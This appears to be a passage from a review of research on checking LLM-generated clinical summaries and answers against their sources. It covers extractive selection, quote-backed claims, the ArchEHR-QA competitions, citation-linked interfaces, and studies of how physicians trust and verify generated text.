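*SafeLLM* gives a real example of the third problem. Its answer about when a patient with a kidney stone could go home listed "Stone likely to pass spontaneously" as a condition, but the stone sizes and positions that make this likely were in a separate table. The clinicians considered this a minor omission. Splitting a guideline into lines makes such problems more likely, because a sentence can run over several lines. The UCLH guidelines average about ten words per line and the NICE guidelines about six.

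Selected text can omit context without being misleading. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) uses the term "decontextualization" only when the missing context significantly changes what a statement means.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens in news. They collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extraction systems had produced from 100 articles, and two annotators checked each summary. At least one of five problems affected 30.3% of them:

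| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "it" or "that" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it responds to | 10.7% |
| The selection is misleading in some other way | 4.9% |
| A word such as "it" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A linking word or fragment attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% |

One article said that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on Mount Everest and "that's why" an Indian army team was planning a clean-up. A summary dropped the sentences about trash, so the team seemed to be planning the clean-up because few climbers reach the top.

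The 30.3% figure shouldn't be compared directly with hallucination rates, because most of the problems made a summary ambiguous or incomplete. The two that conflict with the source (the last two rows) affected at most about 5% of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of similar articles contained something the source did not support. Extraction was therefore much safer in that respect, although all these systems predate current LLMs.

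The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article. Neighboring sentences keep their context, which is a reason to quote whole paragraphs, as Yeung does, instead of scattered lines. Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair summaries by replacing a misleading "it" or "that" with the words it stood for. This worked in 16 of 28 cases, but a summary repaired this way is no longer an exact quotation.

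Software that checks generated text may not detect any of this, because it usually tests whether the source supports each sentence, and a copied sentence passes automatically. Zhang and colleagues tried five automatic measures, and only one had more than a weak correlation with the annotators' overall judgments.

There is less evidence from medical text. Zhang and colleagues checked 23 extractive summaries of medical papers and found nine problems of the kinds in the table. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (Ather, Saif and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network, not an LLM, to select about 30% of the sentences from chest X-ray reports and accounts of hospital stays. All the extracts had a perfect automatic score for source support. By other automatic measures, the extracts from accounts of hospital stays omitted 85% of the findings and often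 failed to preserve negations.

People who checked ten of the hospital-stay extracts put the omissions at 21%, lower than the automatic measure did, probably because it counted many findings that they did not think important. They judged only 87% of the findings in the extracts to be correct, even though the software had copied every sentence word for word. That percentage is very uncertain, because it comes from ten extracts and there is no report of how well the checkers agreed, but it confirms that the problem occurs in clinical text.

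### How much to select

The best evidence on how well LLMs select text comes from patient notes. In the *ArchEHR-QA* competition, systems answer patients' questions about a hospital stay from an excerpt of their notes with numbered sentences. The excerpts averaged only 26 sentences, and the organizers marked each sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*). The highest F1 for finding essential sentences was 58.8%. The system with that score found 72% of them, but about half of the sentences it cited were not essential.

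Selecting the essential sentences is difficult partly because people do not always agree on which ones are essential. Soni and colleagues scored the systems first with preliminary labels and then with reconciled labels. The system with the best F1 for essential sentences under the preliminary labels fell to twelfth after the labels were reconciled.

Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tested the choice between short and complete selections more cleanly than *SafeLLM* did. They had several newer models, including GPT-5.2, pick sentences for the 2026 competition, and varied how many votes a sentence needed. On 20 practice cases, the results with the same number of worked examples in the prompt were:

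| Rule | Selected sentences that belonged | Needed sentences found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a sentence if a majority of votes favor it | 73% | 42% | 53% |
| Keep a sentence if it gets any vote | 65% | 64% | 64% |

Selecting every sentence with at least one vote found about 50% more of the needed sentences but more than doubled the number of irrelevant ones. With further processing, the system that used this rule scored 61.9% on the competition's test cases.

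Irankhah and Fodeh conclude that missing evidence seems more harmful than extra sentences, but their results show only that missing evidence lowers F1 more. F1 weights precision and recall equally, whereas for a clinician, how much an error matters depends on the sentence. A missing line about when not to give a drug could harm the patient, while an extra line about diet takes a few seconds to read.

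## Generated answers with supporting quotes attached

A clinician who receives only selected lines still has to work out the answer from them. In a hybrid design, the LLM writes the answer and attaches a quotation to each claim, so the clinician reads ordinary prose and can check it on the same screen. For the invented ulcer note, the answer might be "She bled from a duodenal ulcer in 2021 while taking naproxen", with the quotation "EGD: duodenal ulcer, clipped." underneath.

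The claim is true and the quotation is exact, but the quotation confirms only the ulcer. The bleeding, the year and the naproxen are in the sentence before it, so the physician still has to open the note. In tests on clinical guidelines, incomplete quotations like this one were by far the most common reason that claims from current LLMs failed a check.

### Links to whole web pages

Many chatbots cite whole web pages instead of passages. SourceCheckup, a 2025 framework by Wu and colleagues, used an LLM to check whether the web sources cited in medical answers supported them. According to the summary in *Verifiable by Construction*, half or more of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that the problem also affected models that retrieve sources before answering. It recommends asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether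 it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists, so the reader has to search the page to check the other two.

### Four checks on each claim

*Verifiable by Construction*, published by Johns Hopkins University researchers in September 2026, tested whether LLMs can support their claims with short quotes. The study used four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 guideline subsections: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the topic with a patient.

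An LLM retrieved guideline sections for each question once, and all 14 models under test answered from the same sections, so differences in search cannot explain differences in their scores. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a section label and a short exact quote after each claim. The checks then ran in this order:

1. **Is there a claim?** An LLM, deepseek-v4-flash, kept the sentences that made a checkable clinical statement.
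2. **Does the claim have a citation?** A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Is the quote exact?** Software looked for the quote in the cited section. It ignored differences in capitals and formatting, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle.
4. **Does the quote support the whole claim?** An LLM judge, again deepseek-v4-flash, read the question, the claim and its exact quotes. It rated the support as full, partial or absent, or recorded a contradiction.

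The last check resembles the citation coverage that Worledge and colleagues measured, but it is stricter because the judge saw only the quotes from the guideline, whereas their raters could read a quote in its original context.

### Exact quotes, incomplete support

The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each stage, for eight of the 14 models. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found better quotes.

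| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
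| kimi-k3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the models copied text reliably. All 1,065 of claude-opus-5's quotes passed the exactness check, compared with 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's. A lookup that inserts the stored text would therefore help some small models, but it would not help claude-opus-5, which copied accurately but quoted too little.

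The scores of the weakest models depend partly on how citations are counted. For example, gpt-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer. If each citation could count for up to five claims instead of one, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. But a reader would still have to work out which quote belonged to which sentence.

Long sentences explain some of claude-opus-5's low score, because a sentence with more details needs more evidence. More than half of its claims with exact quotes had at least 35 words, compared with under a third of gpt-5.4's. But gpt-5.4 did better at every length. If claude-opus-5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as gpt-5.4, its quotes would have fully supported about 45% of them instead of 38%, by a rough calculation from the published rates. The figure for gpt-5.4 was 77%. (These percentages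 leave out claims without an exact quote.)

The prompt also contributed, because it specified a "SHORT" quote. When the researchers instead requested a quote that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5, 88.2% for gpt-5.4 and 88.6% for gpt-5-mini. Quotes became 27% longer on average, which adds little reading. These results suggest that developers should test their instructions before concluding that a model is unsuitable.

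The results also varied between runs. Over three runs with the original prompt, claude-opus-5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and gpt-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. The main results come from the first run, in which both models had their lowest scores. The gap between these two models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 could easily change in another run.

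Even the best scores are less impressive for whole answers than for single claims. With the original prompt, gpt-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer. If each claim independently had a 75.6% chance of being fully supported, every claim would be fully supported in only about half of the answers. The true share could be higher if the claims without full support are concentrated in a few answers.

### How a claim can go beyond its quote

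The researchers sorted the incomplete matches into four types. The examples in this table are invented, and the shares combine the counts for all 14 models:

| Type of mismatch | Quote | Claim | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "Offer apixaban if the risk of stroke is high." | "Offer her apixaban, and check her kidney function first." | 86.6% |
| Raised certainty | "A drug to protect the stomach may be considered." | "She should take a drug to protect her stomach." | 9.3% |
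| Widened population | "In patients over 75, check hemoglobin every six months." | "Check hemoglobin every six months in all patients." | 3.7% |
| Association turned into cause | "Patients who took the drug with food had fewer bleeds." | "Taking the drug with food prevents bleeds." | 0.4% |

An unsupported addition is a point in the claim that the quote doesn't mention. Quoting more text can fix this. In the other three types, the quote addresses the point but the claim overstates it, so the claim has to change.

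The easiest mismatch to overlook may be a claim that is stated more strongly than the quote attached to it. The two can concern the same drug and the same patient and differ only in wording, with "may be considered" in the quote and "should" in the claim. Guideline committees use such wording to show how strongly they recommend something, so the change could make an optional treatment appear required.

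In a real example of an unsupported addition, claude-opus-5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure). The quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start, so a clinician could not have prescribed from the quote alone.

### Why partial support does not mean a false claim

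The starting date may be correct and may appear elsewhere in the guideline. Partial support means only that the attached quote does not prove the whole claim. The judge found that only two of the 7,049 claims with exact quotes contradicted their quotes.

To see how many additions had a basis in the guidelines, the researchers had deepseek-v4-flash search the sections that each model had read. Software then confirmed that any new quotes were exact. For claude-opus-5, the 658 claims divide up as follows:

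| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Original quotes gave full support | 244 |
| The search found the missing support | 316 |
| The claim overstated its quote | 54 |
| An addition still had no supporting quote | 31 |
| The claim had no exact quote to begin with | 13 |

The search raised the share of claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims without full support therefore seem to have come from the guideline text, although the model did not show where. A product could run the same search before it displays an answer. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, because an LLM judged whether the new quotes were sufficient and the paper reports no human check of those judgments.

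A fully supported claim can still be wrong. The researchers measured whether a reader could verify the claims, not whether the advice was correct, complete or safe. They did not have clinicians use the answers, and they did not measure how long checking took.

The test was also easier than real use, because every question came from a guideline passage that contained the answer. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions, and one suggested rewording five.

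### How reliable was the LLM judge?

The support scores depend on an LLM's judgment, so two of the researchers independently labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the LLM's ratings. The LLM agreed with one researcher on 91.4% of the pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.86) and with the other on 88.6% (0.81). The researchers agreed with each other on 91.4% (0.85). The LLM therefore agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, although neither researcher was independent of the project.

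Their disagreements suggest that the judge was slightly too strict. Both people confirmed all 30 of its "full support" ratings in the sample, but of the 30 pairs it rated partial, one person considered four fully supported and the other considered five. If the same proportion of claude-opus-5's partial ratings were too strict, its full-support score would rise from 37% to between 45% and 47%. This correction is rough because the sample was small and covered several models, but even with it, claude-opus-5 would still be far behind gpt-5.4.

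Two other LLMs repeated the judging on all the claims that had exact quotes:

| Judge | Full support, claude-opus-5 | Full support, gpt-5.4 | Full support, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 37.8% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 38.9% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 29.6% | 64.1% | 65.9% |

The order of the three models did not change, but grok-4.3 was a much stricter judge. A score such as 75% therefore means little without the name of the judge, and scores from studies with different judges are hard to compare. gpt-5-mini showed no sign of favoring its own answers, since it rated them slightly lower than deepseek-v4-flash did.

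The human check covered the level of support but not the type of mismatch, so the shares for each type are less reliable. For example, deepseek-v4-flash flagged 40 cases of raised certainty in claude-opus-5's answers, and gpt-5-mini flagged 22.

### Patients' questions and hospital notes

The ArchEHR-QA competitions apply a similar design to clinical notes. A system answers a patient's question in up to 75 words and cites the supporting note sentences by number. The answers are meant to help clinicians reply to patients' messages, so they should be in professional language. Any simplification for patients would come later.

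Each question and its note come from different people. The organizers took real questions from public health forums and matched them with notes about similar cases from MIMIC-III and a newer version of that database. In one case, the question is about a man and the note is about a woman. The matching makes it possible to share the data, but a note may not contain what the questioner wanted to know.

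In 2025, 29 teams submitted 75 systems. The overall score was the average of two parts. The first was the F1 for citing essential sentences. The second combined six automatic measures of how closely the answer resembled a reference text, including shared words, similar meaning and shared medical concepts. In the final results that Soni and colleagues published, the leading systems were very close:

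| System | Citation F1 | Similarity to clinicians' answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMAR | 58.8% | 35.0% | 46.9% |
| FK | 57.3% | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| unibuc-sd | 58.4% | 32.7% | 45.6% |
| Organizers' baseline | 43.7% | 32.6% | 38.1% |

The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B with a simple prompt and no worked examples. About 65% of the sentences it cited were essential, the highest share of any system, but it cited only a third of all the essential sentences. The better systems mostly selected evidence before writing the answer.

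The choice of reference text strongly affected the ranking. Soni and colleagues initially compared the answers with the essential note sentences and the questions, and a system from DMIS Lab ranked first, with 53.7% overall. When they used clinicians' answers as the reference and corrected the sentence labels, the system fell to nineteenth, with 34.1%. Its citation F1 fell by only about six points, but its similarity score fell from 48.8% to 15.4%. This is probably because its answers stayed close to the wording of the notes, which only the first method rewarded.

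### A correct citation with an unsupported claim

The 2025 citation score measures whether a system cited the right sentences, but not whether those sentences support what it wrote. In one of the organizers' examples, a patient with sludge in the bile duct asks whether medication could have cleared it without an endoscopic procedure. A sample system answer begins with the claim that medication alone may not clear the blockage, citing sentence 1 of the note. That sentence describes doctors placing a stent to drain the bile duct and does not mention medication.

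Sentence 1 is on the list of essential sentences, so the citation counts as correct. The checks in *Verifiable by Construction* would count the statement about medication as an unsupported addition. Under the rules on ArchEHR-QA's 2025 task page, the scoring could also ignore answer sentences without citations, so a system could add an uncited hallucination without lowering its citation score.

The 2026 competition separated the stages. ArchEHR-QA set up four tasks, each with its own leaderboard, and teams could enter any of them. Irankhah and Fodeh entered all four, and their test scores give an idea of the relative difficulty:

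| Task | What the system produces | Measure | Their test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | The patient's question in at most 15 words | Similarity to a clinician's version | 27.1% |
| Evidence selection | The smallest set of sentences that supports an answer | F1 | 61.9% |
| Answer writing | An answer of at most 75 words | Similarity to a clinician's answer | 31.0% |
| Evidence matching | The note sentences behind each sentence of a clinician's answer | F1 | 80.4% |

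A good answer can get a low similarity score because it uses different words from the clinician's, so the 31.0% for writing is not a percentage of correct answers and is not on the same scale as the 80.4% for matching. The two F1 scores are easier to compare, and they suggest that finding the source of a finished statement is easier than deciding which facts an answer needs, although the test sets differed. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) explain in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that the matching task used the 100 test cases from 2025 as well as 47 new ones, while the other tasks used only the new cases.

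*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reports first place in evidence matching and third in answer writing, using prompts without further training. Their matching score must therefore have been at least the 80.4% that Irankhah and Fodeh reached. *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (AL-Smadi, 2026) reports a score of 67.2% on the 100 older cases and attributes it to the lack of training data, since the organizers provided only 20 annotated cases for development.

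A high matching score does not show that software can detect false statements, because the answers in this task came from clinicians who had read the notes, and nearly every sentence should have had a source. The clinicians' citations also contain mistakes, so a system could lose points for finding the right sentence. In one published case, the reference answer cites sentence 6 for an X-ray that showed pneumonia, but the X-ray is in sentence 5.

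### What human readers thought of the answers

Automatic scores don't show whether an answer would help anyone, so the organizers also collected human ratings. In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) had medical students rate 2,800 answers from 28 systems on 100 cases, with three students rating each answer. By majority vote, 45.9% fully and directly answered the question, and 88.3% used evidence from the note.

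An answer needed only one statement supported by the note to count toward the 88.3%, so that figure does not measure faithfulness. In 3.6% of the answers, a majority of the students found that the note refuted at least one statement. This share was 14.0% under a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable raters. Neither estimate of refuted answers is precise, because the students often disagreed about the use of evidence (kappa = 0.22).

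One of the worst answers concerned an 88-year-old woman who received antibiotics in the hospital after a head injury. According to the note, she was developing pneumonia. The system wrote that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the injury, and cited two sentences, one about monitoring for brain swelling and bleeding and the other about physical therapy. The answer was fluent and plausible, and a reader who saw the citation numbers but did not open the citations would have had little reason to doubt it.

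Soni and Demner-Fushman then compared the students' rankings of the systems with rankings by automatic scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Citation F1 had a tau of only 0.33 to 0.39 with the students' rankings for use of evidence, so it put roughly two out of three pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, compared with half by guessing. Soni and Demner-Fushman think this is because most systems choose their citations in a separate step, so a good citation score may be a poor guide to how the written answer uses the evidence.

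Overlap with the note's wording correlated better with the use of evidence, with a tau of 0.55 to 0.66. But systems that stayed closer to the note tended to rank lower for answering the patient's question, with a tau of about −0.4. Systems most often received low ratings for answering because they reworded the note without addressing what the patient asked. The 28 systems differed in many ways, so these correlations cannot show that closeness to the note caused the poorer answers.

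## Physicians using summaries that link back to the notes

Unlike the students who rated the ArchEHR-QA answers, a physician admitting a patient has to use the information in a summary. The summary is worth having only if it makes that work faster or better. Verma and colleagues tested this by timing physicians as they answered questions about real patients, with and without a generated summary.

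### A heart failure summary with footnotes

The summaries were for patients admitted to the hospital with heart failure. Software produced them in four steps:

1. It selects a few recent notes, such as the latest discharge summary, outpatient visit and heart ultrasound report.
2. GPT-4o reads each note and extracts the details on a fixed list. The list includes the type of heart failure, past procedures, medication and "dry weight" (the patient's weight without excess fluid).
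3. Software groups the details by topic and keeps the type and date of the note that each came from.
4. GPT-4o turns them into a summary under set headings, with references at the bottom. Its instructions include pointing out where the notes conflict.

An LLM both extracts the details and writes the summary, so, unlike in Yeung's design, the extracted details are not guaranteed to be exact quotations. The references identify the note but not the sentence, and physicians could not click on them. To check a statement, they had to find the note in the EHR and look for the passage.

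Eight physicians reviewed the same eight patients, alternating between using the EHR alone and using it with a summary. For each patient they answered 19 questions, such as whether the patient had received a heart ultrasound in the last six months. The researchers marked the answers against those of two team members who had searched the records without a time limit.

| | EHR only | EHR and summary | p-value |
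|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes | 0.46 |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% | 0.42 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 30 reviews in each group, the study could have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for time, which treats the reviews as independent, runs from almost three minutes faster per patient with the summary to about one minute slower. For accuracy, the interval runs from about five percentage points worse with the summary, or one question in 19, to about three points better.

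The paper's abstract gives different accuracy figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, which put the summaries slightly ahead instead of slightly behind. These figures compare answers that physicians took from the summary with answers they took from the EHR. The physicians chose when to use the summary, and they may have used it for the easier questions.

### Seven answers in ten came from the summary alone

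When physicians had a summary, they reported relying on it exclusively for 69.5% of the questions. They were instructed to name the EHR as their source if they had opened it at any point to verify the summary, so the 69.5% also measures how often they reported not checking the summary against the EHR.

How often physicians checked the notes varied with the question. For past heart procedures, dry weight and valve disease, they used only the summary about 83% of the time, compared with 28% for reasons not to give an ACE inhibitor (a common type of heart drug). Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something that appears in a summary than to trust that something missing from the summary is also missing from the record. References do not help with this, because they are attached only to what the summary includes.

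About one in eight answers taken from the summary was wrong. Answers from the EHR were wrong about as often, so physicians did not obviously lose accuracy by skipping the check. But nobody tested how many of the wrong answers physicians would have corrected by reading the notes.

### Why heavy use may not have caused the faster reviews

The more questions physicians answered from the summary, the faster they finished. The correlation was fairly strong, at −0.62, where −1 would mean heavier use always went with a faster review. Verma and colleagues present this as a sign that summaries can save time for physicians who use them well. However, they randomized only whether a physician had a summary, and each physician chose how much to use it.

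One possible explanation is that the quality of the summary affected both how much physicians used it and how long they took. One physician wrote that a summary gave "NA" for several items, including the type of heart failure in a patient who had heart failure, and "then I stopped using the summary as much for that patient". Another found one summary "completely wrong" and became wary of the rest. Physicians would have used a bad summary less and taken longer, even if good summaries saved no time.

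Patients with simple histories could produce the same pattern, because their records are quick to review and easy to summarize. The statistical model did not adjust for the patient, because doing so made the fit worse by the criterion the researchers used. It did adjust for the physician and for case order, which mattered because physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first case and 8.57 on their last.

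Even if heavy use did save time, part of the saving may have come from physicians checking less and not opening the EHR. The randomized comparison avoids these problems. It found an average saving of 51 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

The physicians were more optimistic. Seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely to use them. The questionnaire may have understated the benefit, because physicians could see from its questions what to look for, whereas on a ward they have to remember what to ask.

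### A trial that did find a time saving

Duke University's health system built a tool called Scout, which searches a patient's whole record in response to a typed request and writes an answer. Each claim has a citation, and for claims from notes, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage. This saves the reader from searching the note for it, which the physicians in the heart failure study had to do.

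*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a crossover trial with 20 participants in seven specialties. Ten were physicians, and the others were nurses, physician assistants, transplant coordinators and similar staff. Each completed a realistic task for ten patients, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five patients and only the EHR for the other five, for a total of 200 cases.

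The average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including writing the request and waiting for the answer. (These are geometric means, so a few very slow cases affect them less than they would ordinary averages.) Perceived workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 32.8 to 24.1. Senior physicians who did not know which tool a participant had used scored the finished work on a scale from 0 to 10.

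| Outcome | Effect of Scout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 37.6% shorter | 31.1% to 43.5% shorter |
| Workload (0–100) | −8.7 points | −12.0 to −5.5 |
| Accuracy (0–10) | +0.20 points | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness (0–10) | +0.84 points | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance (0–10) | +0.05 points | −0.33 to +0.43 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point in quality, and all three intervals exclude a loss that large. On the accuracy scale, a full point can be the difference between work with no clinically significant errors and work with an error of moderate relevance.

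The larger sample does not fully explain why Scout saved time and the heart failure summaries did not. A 37.6% saving in the heart failure study would have been almost four minutes per patient, which is outside the rough interval given above. The tools also did different jobs. Scout wrote an answer in the format the participant requested, while physicians had to search the heart failure summary's fixed layout, which some found counterintuitive.

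The trial is good evidence that Scout as a whole saves time, but it does not show what the citations contributed, because no group used Scout without them. The outcomes also did not include how often participants opened a citation. The researchers had asked participants to verify their work, and participants may have followed that request more faithfully than they would on a busy shift. Scout's developers ran the trial, and each grader had written the task and chosen the patients for the specialty they graded.

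Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points out of 100 lower with Scout, although the graders did not rate it lower. Gao and colleagues think that people become more familiar with the material when they find the facts in the record than when they read a generated answer. Frustration was about the same with both tools.

The researchers also checked all 187 claims in a sample of five Scout outputs against the patients' charts. They counted six claims (3.2%) as unsupported. Two of these were true but lacked a proper citation, and the others included outdated findings that newer notes contradicted. A reader who follows a link to an older note cannot tell that its finding is outdated unless they know a newer note exists.

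### One click to the most similar sentence

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes another interface. Clicking any sentence in the summary opens the source note alongside, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

The software computes an embedding of the summary sentence and of every sentence in the note it came from, then matches the summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest cosine similarity. It classifies the summary sentence as "verified" if the similarity is 0.70 or more and "unverified" otherwise. The developers chose 0.70 by reviewing matches with clinicians and did not formally validate it.

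"Verified" is a misleading name for this category, because two sentences can be very similar and still disagree. "She has a bleeding duodenal ulcer" and "She had a bleeding duodenal ulcer, now healed" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may well be close. The colon lesion in McInerney and colleagues' study was an error of this kind. A correct summary sentence can also fall below 0.70, because good rewriting lowers the similarity score, as Ahsan and colleagues noted, and because the software does not expand abbreviations.

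Using similarity to find a passage is safer than using it to approve a claim. If the software highlights "Rpt EGD 2022 healed" for a summary sentence about a bleeding ulcer, a physician who clicks will see the contradiction, but one who trusts a "verified" label may never click. The interface also highlights only one note sentence per summary sentence. For "She bled from a duodenal ulcer in 2021 while taking naproxen", it could highlight the sentence about the bleed or the one about the ulcer but not both, although the rest of the note would be on the screen.

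Forty-six clinicians and medical students tried the interface in video sessions of about 30 minutes. They gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Many said they wanted to check only important or unexpected statements, and that one click let them do this without losing their place.

These ratings show that the participants liked the interface, but not that it made them more accurate. The two patient charts were synthetic, and clinicians had helped refine the summaries beforehand. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checks took or whether participants noticed errors, and they state that the study cannot show whether the links help clinicians find unsupported claims. All three researchers hold shares in the company that developed the interface. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024, so the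 participants had less experience with generated summaries than clinicians have now.

### Do links help readers catch errors?

The clearest evidence that linked summaries can help readers comes from patients. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in GPT-4's summaries of medical notes to the matching phrases in the notes. Hovering over a phrase highlights its source. An invented phrase either has no link or links to a related passage that may contradict it.

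The analysis included 20 participants, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council. They answered questions about points where real GPT-4 hallucinations made a summary disagree with its note. With links, they answered 70% correctly and took 1.8 minutes per question, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without links. When experts had corrected the summaries, participants answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

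Participants in both conditions had the full note beside the summary, so those without links could have found the errors by reading it. Most did not, and they were about as confident in their answers as participants with links. People who miss an error in a summary may not realize they should look again.

The 70% is probably higher than physicians would achieve on a ward. A typical note in this study had 300 words, and every question directed the reader to an error. A clinician reading a summary of several hundred notes has no such prompt. However, physicians know more medicine than the participants did and may recognize some errors without a link.

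Experts reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct. Another 18 joined phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong, often because the summary was wrong too. The experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to review and correct one summary of about 150 words and its links.

Clinicians can miss errors even when they read the source and have software to help. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible hallucinations and omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians read each source and its summary, then edited the summary. With the flags, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the hallucinated sentences. They may have left some of the others alone because they did not consider them errors. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

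### Citations can make wrong advice more convincing

The presence of a citation can also affect readers who do not study it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions, first alone and then with an LLM's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study also looked at cases in which the physician and the LLM had disagreed:

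| Situation | Good outcome | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right | Physician adopts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, LLM wrong | Physician resists the advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations made physicians more willing to change their minds, whether their first answer was right or wrong. The gain in the first row is 43 points and the loss in the second is 57, so citations improve accuracy overall only if the first situation is at least 1.3 times as common as the second. That is likely with a good LLM, but citations would still lead more of the physicians who were right at first to switch to a wrong answer. The advice that came with supporting citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

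These were medical questions rather than summaries of a patient's notes, and a source can support a general statement that is wrong for a particular case. A physician who opens the note behind a false summary is more likely to notice the error, because the note is about the same patient.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, even though the evidence was in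 front of them in the mammogram on the screen.

### Less trust, but no more editing

If readers trust generated text too much, an interface that shows the text's weaknesses might make them more careful. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested one such interface, PaperTrail, with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, none of them clinicians. PaperTrail splits an LLM's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in a set of research papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary citations that opened the quoted source text.

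Participants edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars, one with each interface. They could ask an LLM questions about the four source papers while editing.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

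Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants became more suspicious of the LLM but changed its text no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a cluttered new interface in about 20 minutes left little energy for editing.

The similarity score counts changed words, so it cannot distinguish a corrected error from a change of style. A participant who checked ten claims and found them all correct would have had no reason to edit. The study therefore shows that lower trust did not lead to more rewriting, but it does not show whether participants caught more errors.

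The study may also overstate how much people check, because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants for reasons that included finishing each task in under ten minutes without using the interface's features. Those exclusions were sensible for a test of the features, but a tired clinician at the end of a shift might behave the same way.

### How much do clinicians say they check?

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least once a week mostly used ChatGPT to draft letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

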